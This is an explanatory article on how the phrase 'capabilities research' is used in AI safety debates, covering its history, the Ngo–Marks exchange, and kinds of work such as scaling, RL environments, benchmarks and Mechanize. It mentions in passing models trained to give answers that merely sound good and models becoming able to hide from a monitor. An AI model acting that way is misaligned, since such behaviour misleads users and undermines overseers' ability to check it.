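# What "capabilities research" means in AI safety debates

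## What does "capabilities research" mean, and why is it used as a reproach?

In debates about AI safety, "capabilities research" means work that makes AI systems able to do more. People usually contrast it with safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. AI companies use the phrase as a plain job description, but people who fear that advanced AI could lead to human extinction often use it to accuse researchers of bringing that danger closer. People apply the phrase to training larger models, to building products, and sometimes to projects that the researchers themselves regard as safety research.

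That last use caused a long argument in 2026. Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) argued that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had spent a decade advancing capabilities in the name of safety. Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, posted it on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. The essay is mostly history, but one of its two current examples is scalable oversight, the search for ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. Ngo thought this might be the next big bottleneck for capabilities, because models improve fastest where something can score their attempts, as a computer can score a chess game or test a program. A strategy memo is harder to score. A reliable way of grading memos would help people catch a model's errors, but it would also give developers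 a new signal to train on. Ngo expected most of this research to be good enough to produce training data for current models but not good enough to oversee much stronger ones.

Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at the AI company Anthropic, replied in the comments about alignment work as a whole. Marks accepted that much of it had made AI more commercially valuable and thought this was almost inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But Marks argued that the benefits should be counted too, since a model that is useless on tasks without a checkable answer is also useless for investigating why another model misbehaved. Marks also doubted that the distinction between capabilities and alignment "carves reality at its joints". Ngo didn't defend the distinction either, having concluded that "alignment research" was too corrupted a term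 to rally behind. The two agreed on much of what alignment work does, but disagreed about whether it had been worth doing.

### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system is able to do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. A model that could write working malware but refuses every request to do so still has the capability. General capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, help across many tasks. Skill at chess is of little use outside chess, but better planning can help someone write software, run a chemistry experiment or commit a burglary. The worry about capabilities research therefore centers on general capabilities.

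Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend, and alignment research tries to increase it. In principle, a system can be aligned or misaligned at any level of capability. In practice, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a failure reflects poor capability or poor alignment. A chatbot may give a false answer because it lacks the correct information or because its training rewarded answers that merely sound good, and the user sees the same answer either way.

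Safety research includes alignment research and any other research meant to prevent harm from AI systems, such as work on containing a system that might be misaligned or stopping criminals from misusing one. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, so "pushing the frontier" means building something more capable than anything that exists yet. Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some level of capability, usually one at which it would transform society. Saying that a project "shortens timelines" is a polite way to criticize it as capabilities research.

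### The argument behind the reproach

People who use the phrase as a criticism seldom write out the whole argument. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Danger: a sufficiently capable AI system that nobody has learned to align could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.
2. Time: learning to align such systems, and preparing institutions for them, takes years of work that is not finished.
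3. Acceleration: research on general capabilities brings such systems sooner and so leaves fewer of those years.
4. Balance: nothing the research gives in return makes up for the years lost.

If all four premises hold, capabilities research is harmful, and anyone who accepts them but still does it should explain why. But each premise has different doubters.

Anyone who expects AI to go well by default will reject the premise that it is dangerous, and the rest of the argument then has little force. One LessWrong writer who had urged the community to be more hostile to AI development conceded that the case for slowing research makes sense only for readers who think AI will probably kill everyone. That may concede too much, since a smaller chance of catastrophe would still be a reason to slow research. But it would have to be weighed against what AI might do for medicine or poverty, and the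 right choice would no longer be obvious.

The time premise has support from inside the industry. In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarizes a report on automated AI research, meaning AI systems that build further AI systems. According to a passage he quotes from the report, faster progress of this kind would make it harder for researchers, executives, policymakers and the public "to notice, understand, and intervene". The forecast covers one especially fast route, so it supports the premise less directly for ordinary, slower progress.

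One objection to the time premise accepts that safety research needs time but holds that time is more useful once there are relevant systems to study. The 2022 LessWrong post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* argued that safety researchers cannot do much until they can see what advanced AI looks like. Its author had given up AI strategy research because every paper rested on assumptions about systems that did not exist. Language models then supplied real cases to study. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would make up plausible answers to questions it knew nothing about, a flaw that even a researcher interested only in capabilities would want to fix. On this view, doing capabilities research now lengthens the period in which people can study the relevant kind of system.

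One commenter objected that most capabilities work teaches almost nothing of this kind. In the commenter's analogy, an engineer who tries a new engine and learns only that it runs better than expected has gained a few bits of information, and would have to open it up and put thermometers and pressure sensors inside to understand it. The author replied that you need an engine before you can put sensors in it. Another commenter used made-up numbers to illustrate the disagreement, asking whether it would be better to have ten years to work on safety, with the relevant kind of AI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. The first option gives more time overall, but the second gives more time with the relevant AI. The choice depends on how many years of work without that AI equal one year with it, and nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate this.

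Another reply was that early capabilities research gives safety researchers useful time only if it makes later progress more gradual. If it just makes everything happen sooner, the effect is the same as putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some years and then waking them to carry on.

An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in capabilities. People who reject the acceleration premise often say that using it up now leaves less for a dangerous leap later. Ngo quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, predicting that more investment in language models now would "significantly slow down progress later". Ngo also recalls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped taking Altman's argument at face value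 after hearing of his plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power instead of using up the surplus.

Ngo's better objection is to the overhang argument itself, whose soundness does not depend on Altman's motives. Early progress can slow later progress only if some resource runs out, and if people use the same argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and chip supply, nothing is left to run out. The argument is weaker still if AI systems can soon improve themselves through software alone, as several safety researchers now think possible, because a shortage of chips would not hold them back. Marks, who disagreed with Ngo on much else, agreed that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

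The other common response to the acceleration premise is that somebody else would do the same work a little later, so one person's contribution changes almost nothing. This replaceability argument has some force in a crowded field, but it is easy to abuse. A commenter under Ngo's essay called one version of it "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people credit themselves with the good effects of their work and dismiss the bad effects as inevitable. The argument may also apply to safety work, since someone who would be replaced in building a model might also be replaced in making it safer.

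### Where the phrase came from

The idea predates the phrase. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even when nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people can influence the order in which technologies arrive by delaying harmful ones and speeding up protective ones. He called this differential technological development. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", extended the idea to knowledge and called it differential intellectual progress.

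Muehlhauser's online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* says, in its 2012 chapter on AI and "the problem with solutions", that "AI safety research is in a race against AI capabilities research", after warning that this is an oversimplification. It adds that capabilities research was winning. The phrase "capabilities research" has no known inventor. Muehlhauser used it as though readers would understand it, so it may already have been in circulation.

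Differential development is about the relative speed of capabilities and safety progress, so it allows a project that advances capabilities a little and safety a lot. Critics who use "capabilities research" as a simple reproach object to the advance in capabilities without comparing it to the advance in safety.

Not every early use of the term carried blame. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a post titled *Groundwork for AI Safety Engineering*. The post notes that safety research for autonomous systems such as Mars rovers "continues to lag behind system capabilities work". This is an ordinary engineering complaint that testing has not kept up, and it doesn't blame anyone for building the rovers.

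People who were there disagree about when the tone hardened. In the comments on the 2022 post about capabilities research and alignment progress, the writer who had urged more hostility said that LessWrong had seemed mostly neutral on the subject until their own post two months earlier, and recalled never hearing anyone there suggest getting people to stop contributing to AI development. Another commenter remembered a much older negative attitude and pointed to past attacks on OpenAI. The first writer answered that those attacks were aimed at OpenAI's stated plan of giving AI to everyone, not at machine learning researchers in general. Ngo says that comparing effects on alignment and capabilities began as a background consideration and gained much more weight as the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, grew in the field.

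By 2026 the attitude was common enough that people were criticizing it. In the comments on an earlier essay in Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one reader called "capabilities bad" a local applause light, meaning a slogan people cheer without examining. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, said she was "not anti capabilities" and was skeptical of the distinction as people currently draw it. Another commenter thought the answer was simple enough for a five-year-old: don't lie, don't accelerate capabilities, and don't found capabilities companies.

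Most machine learning researchers take little notice of this criticism, because most of the field works on making systems perform better and its papers report higher scores as good news. At AI companies, the word "capabilities" distinguishes one group of staff from another. Marks, for example, mentions Anthropic's "capabilities staff who care about safety" with no apparent insult. Capabilities jobs also pay well, and a safety researcher in the same thread guessed that one would pay ten times as much.

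Working at a leading AI company affects a person's reputation differently in different circles. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, says that in his circle having done so, especially on capabilities, is "a pretty big hit to your reputation". Others in the thread said that in the wider safety community, former company researchers get the podcast and speaking invitations, while people who stayed away from the companies go unnoticed.

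### The case for shunning, and the replies

In a blunt version of the reproach, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, a user called Agrippa asked in *Agrippa's Shortform* why effective altruists' gatherings were so full of "damned capabilities researchers and AI salespeople". As Agrippa understood it, the movement had agreed that capabilities research was about the worst thing a person could legally do, yet it welcomed people who did it to its parties. The complaint was about ordinary jobs at OpenAI and its competitors, and excluded people who believed that safety research requires some advance in capabilities. Agrippa wrote that effective altruists would shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and that working in these jobs seemed worse. Agrippa also blamed 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization close to the movement, for advertising them.

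Several people replied that safety researchers learn their skills in these jobs. One argued that someone who spends half a career on capabilities and half on safety probably does much more good than someone who never touches AI. Another commenter, probably Agrippa, answered that few people seemed to reach the safety half. The thread has no figures on this. One defender of the skills argument pointed out that it holds only until people can learn just as well, and find openings as easily, by working on alignment directly.

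Another person replied with several reasons for having safety-minded people in the leading companies. AI might relieve poverty and disease, so delaying it could also harm people. Coordination might be easier with fewer companies at the front. The replier thought the strongest reason was replaceability. If effective altruists stay away, less careful people will take the jobs, and careful people had already built the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Those teams are a real achievement, but they mainly support the case for taking safety jobs, and Agrippa was complaining about non-safety jobs. Agrippa also doubted that working from the inside would help, and found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning physicist on the Manhattan Project could have done to lower the risk of nuclear war.

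Some also worried that shunning would backfire. Capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers, and an insulted majority might turn against alignment. Agrippa answered that the size of the majority didn't matter because people are moved by the good opinion of those they admire, and gave becoming vegan under social pressure as an example. That is plausible for someone already inside the movement, but it gives no reason to expect an engineer who has never heard of effective altruism to care. A few participants settled on the milder approach of telling capabilities researchers to their faces that the work was harmful while staying friendly.

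Four years later, someone asked the defender who had noted that the skills argument would hold only for a time, evidently Ngo, what he now thought of the exchange. He answered that Agrippa had been much closer to the truth. But he thought both of them had skipped a question they should have asked before discussing whom to shun: "what do we even mean by alignment research and capabilities research?"

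## Which kinds of work are called capabilities research?

People use the phrase "capabilities research" for work as different as designing chips and selling chatbots. Some of this work improves the best models, while some only applies an existing ability to one more use or makes it cheaper. People who use the phrase as a criticism worry mostly about the best models, so it matters which kinds of work end up improving them.

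Studies of AI progress usually separate computing power, or "compute", from everything else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the rest "software progress" in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The term covers improvements in algorithms or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, the developer can train the same model at half the cost, or a better one at the old cost.

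Published estimates of this gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The range of published estimates is wide partly because outsiders often don't know how much compute a company used, and because models reach top scores on most benchmarks too quickly to reveal a long-term trend.

### Training larger models

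In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers scale this up by giving the model more adjustable numbers, called parameters, and usually more text, which requires more compute. The larger model predicts better and tends to improve at many tasks at once. Scaling up pretraining is the clearest case of capabilities research, and at the leading companies it directly advances the frontier. A university group that trains a small model to study how it works may also use pretraining, but its model is nowhere near the frontier.

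*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites estimates that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year. By the same estimates, compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly a decade, while software made training about 22,000 times more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", but also describes algorithms and data as important.

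Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments suggest that much of software's contribution depended on the growth in compute, although these figures make it look separate and fairly steady.

### More efficient algorithms and architectures

Researchers in this area change how a model is built or how it learns. The best-known example is the Transformer, a 2017 design that replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time. Nearly all current language models are Transformers.

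To find out which changes had mattered, Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions.

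When the two designs were compared at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got better. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of prediction, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a total software gain of 3,360-fold, of which the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352.

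Another factor of 3.7 comes from Chinchilla scaling, which means increasing model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Developers had been putting most of their extra compute into larger models until a 2022 study showed that the text should grow equally. Everything else in the reconstruction adds a factor of only 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is fairer to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes make up 88% of the gain.

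The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the experiments used tiny models and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The two changes still account for most of the gain even if the assumed difference between the curves is wrong by a quarter. But the study stops at 2023, did not test changes in data, and reaches a total well below the usual estimate of 22,000.

If the result is even roughly right, most papers on a better optimizer or a new activation function do little to advance frontier capabilities. Researchers may still struggle to tell whether their own paper is an exception, because a change that matters greatly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

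The gains also go mainly to whoever has the most compute. For a training run of 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would give. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which even a leap in the quality of algorithms would raise capabilities only as far as developers had the training compute to use it.

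Even the speed of algorithmic progress depends on what one compares with. For example, in a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient variant, mixture of experts, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. So someone who says that algorithms improve by some factor each year should say which old algorithm they are comparing against.

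Efficiency also leaves out changes that let models do new things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long documents, which the original Transformer could handle only with impractical amounts of memory. A 2019 technique reduced the memory needed but lost some quality, most of which later techniques recovered. A model that can read a whole codebase at once is clearly more capable, even if it was no cheaper to train.

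### Training data and practice environments

People who work on data collect text, remove junk and duplicates, and write artificial examples. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tries to measure how much this has helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

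The two studies fit together quite well, even though this result seems to contradict the importance of the Transformer. Patel and Han's earliest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and they picked the best balance of model size and text for every combination. Their comparison therefore excludes both of the large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. It covers only the long list of smaller changes, which both studies find added up to little at small scale.

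Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, since these tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Large models may also need less careful selection of text than small ones.

Which data counts as "better" also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse in the experiment than the 2019 collection of web pages, probably because training on ordinary web prose helps more on most of the benchmarks. A benchmark of programming problems might have ranked the collections differently.

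Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for progress that compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI partly agrees, and one of its examples is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a larger model that already has the abilities, so by itself it mostly helps developers catch up.

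Data work now also includes building environments where models practice tasks through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. An environment might be a copy of a travel website on which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Barber and Denain, who drew on interviews with 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

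It is less clear how well the resulting skills transfer to other tasks. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning, which would be a general gain. But one of their interviewees found that training on mathematics tasks carries over less well than training on others. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to the supply chain of firms teaching models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. A system that learned the way people do would not need separate training for so many skills.

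### Training after pretraining

Developers use practice environments mainly in post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers guide the training.

Post-training has recently improved frontier models a great deal. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement in the company's main products came from work done after pretraining. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year.

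A company can also post-train a model for one kind of work. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes RL on an existing open model to make it better at finance, law, consulting and operations. The model gained 4.1 points on average across six benchmarks of professional work. On the company's own test suite, it came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5, at 13 cents a task instead of $6.96. This gives customers cheap office work of nearly frontier quality but doesn't advance the frontier. The training method could still matter more than the model, since most professional work has no answer that a program can check and a frontier company might use the method too.

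### Elicitation, tools and computing at answer time

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show abilities it already has. An engineer might write a better prompt, let the model search the web and run code, or have it make several attempts and keep the best. The whole system can then do more, even if the model's parameters don't change.

Giving a model more time to think also helps, and reasoning models learn in training to use that time well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helps as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer then takes much more compute. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the training rather than the longer thinking.

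This work can advance the frontier immediately, because applying a good method to the best model produces a more capable system. It can also help train the next model. Barber and Denain report that developers save successful attempts at a task and use them as training examples, so an ability that first required elaborate prompting may later need none.

### Chips, data centers and falling prices

Chip designers and data center builders mostly don't do AI research, but training larger models depends on them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. More chips also make existing algorithms more valuable, because the largest algorithmic gains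 appear only at scale.

Chips, software and competition between companies together make AI cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

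A lower price for the same score gives more people access to an existing ability, including people who might misuse it. It doesn't improve the best model, so these figures don't measure progress at the frontier. But making models cheaper to run does help developers train the next one, because RL requires an enormous number of attempts. Patel and Han note that companies train frontier models on far more text than would be efficient for their size, partly to keep down the cost of running them during RL.

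### Narrow applications

Training a network to spot tumors in scans makes an AI system more capable, and so does improving a bank's fraud detection, but neither seems to bring a general and possibly dangerous AI any closer. Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) calls such work applications research, meaning research that improves performance in a fairly narrow domain in a way that is unlikely to carry over very far.

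Ngo thinks most machine learning research is of this kind, because so many companies mainly build products. He argues that people worried about general AI should count it as neither alignment research nor capabilities research. He reserves the term "capabilities research" for work at one end of a spectrum, and his central example is scaling models.

Whether work on applications counts as capabilities research makes a large difference to the claim that capabilities researchers vastly outnumber alignment researchers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 other machine learning researchers for every alignment researcher, and that 90 of them work on applications. Without those 90, the ratio is 10 to 1. That is still lopsided, but far fewer people would have to change jobs to even out the numbers. Ngo calls the statistics in circulation "very misleading" for this reason.

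The category worked better when each task had its own network. Improving a tumor detector in 2018 did nothing for a chess program. Now developers often improve a task by training a general model on it, and Ngo himself says that people now expect performance on many tasks to rise together. A bank that trains an old open model to work with spreadsheets is clearly doing applications research. If a frontier company mixes the same training in with thousands of other tasks, it may improve the model's planning or tool use in general. It helps to ask which model the training changes, and whether anyone has tested that model on other tasks.

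### Products and publicity

Much work at AI companies goes into interfaces, sales and advertising. None of it directly changes what a model can do, so Agrippa's complaint about "AI salespeople" holds only if their work advances frontier capabilities indirectly.

A popular product can help improve AI models by bringing in revenue that pays for training runs and by supplying training data, at least if the company that sells it trains frontier models or works closely with one that does. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, which makes a programming assistant and can build training tasks from its users' data. They also describe partnerships between AI companies and software firms such as Shopify and Benchling, and think it likely that these firms often help build environments or tasks.

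The case for counting publicity as capabilities research is weaker. An impressive demonstration may attract investors and rivals, but it may also alarm voters and regulators, and there is little evidence on which effect is larger. Publicity work is also far from what "research" usually means.

### Hard case: benchmarks and capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and a benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Safety decisions depend on such tests. For example, a company needs to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon before it can judge whether the model needs safeguards against that. Evaluators also have to be good at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, because a test that misses an ability gives false reassurance. They give the model tools, write careful prompts and let it think for a long time.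 Developers do the same things to improve their products.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes measurement and improvement as unusually close in AI, because the metrics for assessing progress are also targets for optimization. In medicine, practical and ethical limits prevent such rapid testing against a benchmark. People who sell training environments see the same closeness. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among Niederman, Yang and Erdil, Yang describes evaluations, benchmarks and RL environments as different ways of measuring how well a model does a task. An environment is more or less a benchmark whose scores are used to train the model.

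According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, evaluations expected to stay difficult for years are saturated within months, and frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. These gains are poor evidence that benchmarks cause progress, because scores would also rise if developers ignored the tests and built better models.

The way the industry makes its training tasks is more direct evidence. Barber and Denain describe coding tasks that resemble SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software. They also describe a firm that offers bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks. One researcher told them that the best people to build tasks are probably those who have created benchmarks that others use. An employee of one startup estimated that customers' requests for training outnumber requests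 for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to 1.

But a good benchmark can be a bad training environment. If a model fails every attempt at a task, RL has no success to reinforce. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, with a smooth range of difficulty above that. A test hard enough to serve as a warning about future models has little training value when it first appears, though it gains some once models begin to pass parts of it. Developers who train too closely on a benchmark may also raise the score without much improving the model's real work. Epoch AI's essay discounts measured progress for this reason, but only slightly, since models do generalize to some extent.

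How much an evaluation helps developers depends a lot on what its makers release. If a team reports that a model can find serious flaws in software but keeps its tasks private, developers learn that the ability exists, which they could probably have found out themselves. A team that publishes thousands of tasks with an automatic grader gives developers something to train on, and a team that publishes its best prompting methods helps every user of the model. The effect also depends on whether companies want to sell the ability. They have strong reasons to make models better at programming, and far weaker ones to make them better at hiding from a monitor. Calling all evaluations capabilities research would discourage tests needed for safety decisions, but a public set of auto-graded programming tasks seems to deserve the name, whatever the intent behind it.

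### Hard case: Mechanize and the sale of training environments

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a startup that would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to automate the whole economy. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded. The company described its potential market as the $60 trillion a year that it said workers around the world earn. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the reaction, including a reply from Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calling Besiroglu "a traitor".

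Another critic saw the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capability work. The criticism is aimed at Epoch as well as the three founders, and it covers two different activities. Epoch publishes estimates of trends in AI and, as Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* explains, creates benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The estimates probably help frontier companies very little, since a company can measure its own training runs and does not need a public estimate somewhere between 1.1 and 300. A difficult mathematics benchmark could be more useful to them, for the reasons above.

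Much of the argument was about loyalty. Donors worried about AI risk had supported Epoch, and some of its critics had thought it was a safety organization. Defenders replied that it had promised only good evidence about AI, and that the founders had been openly skeptical of the standard arguments about risk for some time. Both points may be true, but neither shows whether the new company would advance capabilities.

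The founders hardly disagreed with their critics on that question. They openly wanted AI to become able to do ordinary jobs, which they expected to bring explosive growth and higher living standards. But they rejected the premise that this was especially dangerous. They would have accepted "capabilities research" as a description of their work and objected only to being blamed for it, so it is odd to treat the term as an accusation against them.

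One investor in Mechanize offered a subtler defense of the company. He was less worried by economically useful AI than by an AI made up of "geniuses in a data center", which he saw as the leading companies' goal. In effect, he was describing Mechanize's work as close to applications research. But Mechanize chose software development as its first target, as The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports, and AI companies write software themselves. A critic similarly argued that better RL environments would also help build the "geniuses". An environment for filing expense reports would have been a better example of harmless automation, at least if the skills learned there didn't transfer to other work.

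It is harder to judge how much difference one such firm makes. Good environments are scarce. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 of compute on each task in training, so a badly made task can waste more than it cost to buy. A firm that produces better environments may therefore speed up its customers' work noticeably.

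But Mechanize has many competitors. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the backers of a firm that builds environments for both training and testing. The data company Mercor bought another environment builder that same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). If Mechanize closed, its customers could buy from a competitor or build more of their own environments, as some already do. They would lose some time and perhaps some quality, but nobody outside these companies knows how much.

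The ratings of evidence in the table concern the route to the frontier and not whether the work is harmful.

| Activity | Direct output | Route to the frontier | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | A model that improves at many tasks together | Direct, if the model is better than all earlier ones | Strong |
| Algorithms and architectures | The same performance for less compute, or a new ability such as reading long documents | Direct, mainly through a few changes that pay off at large scale | Fairly strong that contributions are unequal; their exact sizes rest on extrapolation |
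| Training data | Cleaner, larger or artificial collections of text | Direct when frontier developers use it | Moderate; the best experiment used small models |
| RL environments | Practice tasks with graders | Through the companies that train frontier models on them | Moderate; spending is high, but how far skills spread is unclear |
| Training after pretraining | A model that reasons, follows instructions or does one kind of work well | Direct for reasoning; often none for a model adapted to one use | Strong for reasoning models |
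| Elicitation, tools and answer-time computing | More capable behavior from the same model | Direct, and successful attempts can become training data | Moderate; hard to separate from reasoning training |
| Chips and data centers | More compute and cheaper answers | Through larger training runs and more RL | Strong |
| Benchmarks and capability evaluations | Scores, test tasks and elicitation methods | Indirect, as targets and as patterns for training tasks | Suggestive; depends on what the makers release |
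| Narrow applications | Better performance at one task | Usually none, unless a frontier model trains on the task | Mostly argument |
| Products and publicity | Revenue, user data and attention | Indirect, through funding and training material | Some for user data, little for publicity |

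## What makes a piece of research count as capabilities research?

A capability, such as planning, is a property of an AI system that people can test. A research paper has no such property, so calling it capabilities research is a claim about how it relates to AI systems, and that relation could take several forms. Ngo starts from this point in *Defining alignment research*. He argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful mainly as descriptions of AIs, because a system that is good at one task now tends to be good at many, and what it aims at is a separate question. He thinks the two words are much harder to apply to research.

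People who do so anyway use at least five tests, often without noticing when they switch between them:

- Intention: the researchers want to make AI systems more capable.
- Effects: the work makes AI systems more capable, or other people can use it to do so.
- Content and method: the work belongs to a topic, or takes an approach, that is typical of efforts to improve performance.
- Commercial value: the work makes AI products more useful to the people who buy them.
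- Counterfactual effect: AI systems become more capable, or become so sooner, than they would have if these researchers had done something else.

A company that trains the world's best model in order to sell it is doing capabilities research by nearly any of these tests. People mostly argue about projects that meet some of the tests and fail others.

### What the researchers want

One commenter under Ngo's essay preferred to classify research simply by its main goal, as alignment research if the goal is to make AIs aligned and as capabilities research if the goal is to make them more capable. The commenter pointed out that people usually state their motives openly, and that researchers know their own motives better than they know what their work will lead to in ten years.

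Ngo replied with the case of someone who trains a frontier model so that alignment researchers can study it. The intention test would classify this as alignment research, even though training a frontier model is one of the clearest examples of capabilities research. Ngo guessed that a fair number of the people who scale up models at Anthropic see their work this way.

The test also has trouble classifying research done out of curiosity. The commenter accepted that someone who just wants to know how neural networks work is doing neither kind of research, only basic science. Ngo thought this made the classification depend too much on a person's state of mind, since you could read everything Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, has published about the insides of neural networks and still not know whether to call him an alignment researcher. Ngo also feared that funders who used the test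 would reward people for saying the right things about AI risk. The commenter agreed that funders should look at whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, and had meant the definition mainly as advice to researchers about what to think about each morning, which it suits better than sorting papers.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also define a field by its aims, but they use the aim of the project. They count a project as AI safety research if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment", which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophes. They reject the common idea that safety research is mainly about catastrophes from future systems, partly because the same flaw can cause catastrophes and other harms. For example, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making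 instructions because their training text contained both.

They also reject the idea that safety is a branch of engineering, since that would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. Their definition still excludes research that isn't about preventing harm, such as potentially valuable work on how AI could allow new forms of political representation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on practical grounds that a field organized this way would rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and would therefore prevent more of it. But that benefit would come mostly from the ranking. The definition doesn't depend on how much a project helps, so a well-meant project that makes things worse still counts as safety research. They also allow a project to belong to more than one field, so on their view a project could be both safety research and capabilities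 research. A researcher accused of advancing capabilities therefore can't rebut the accusation just by showing that the project is meant to prevent harm.

### What the work leads to

Ngo names three problems with classifying research by its effects rather than by the researchers' motives. The most basic is that nobody can reliably predict the effects of good research. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth, and Darwin studied barnacles and finches and found principles that govern all life. Ngo expects big discoveries about neural networks to be just as widely useful.

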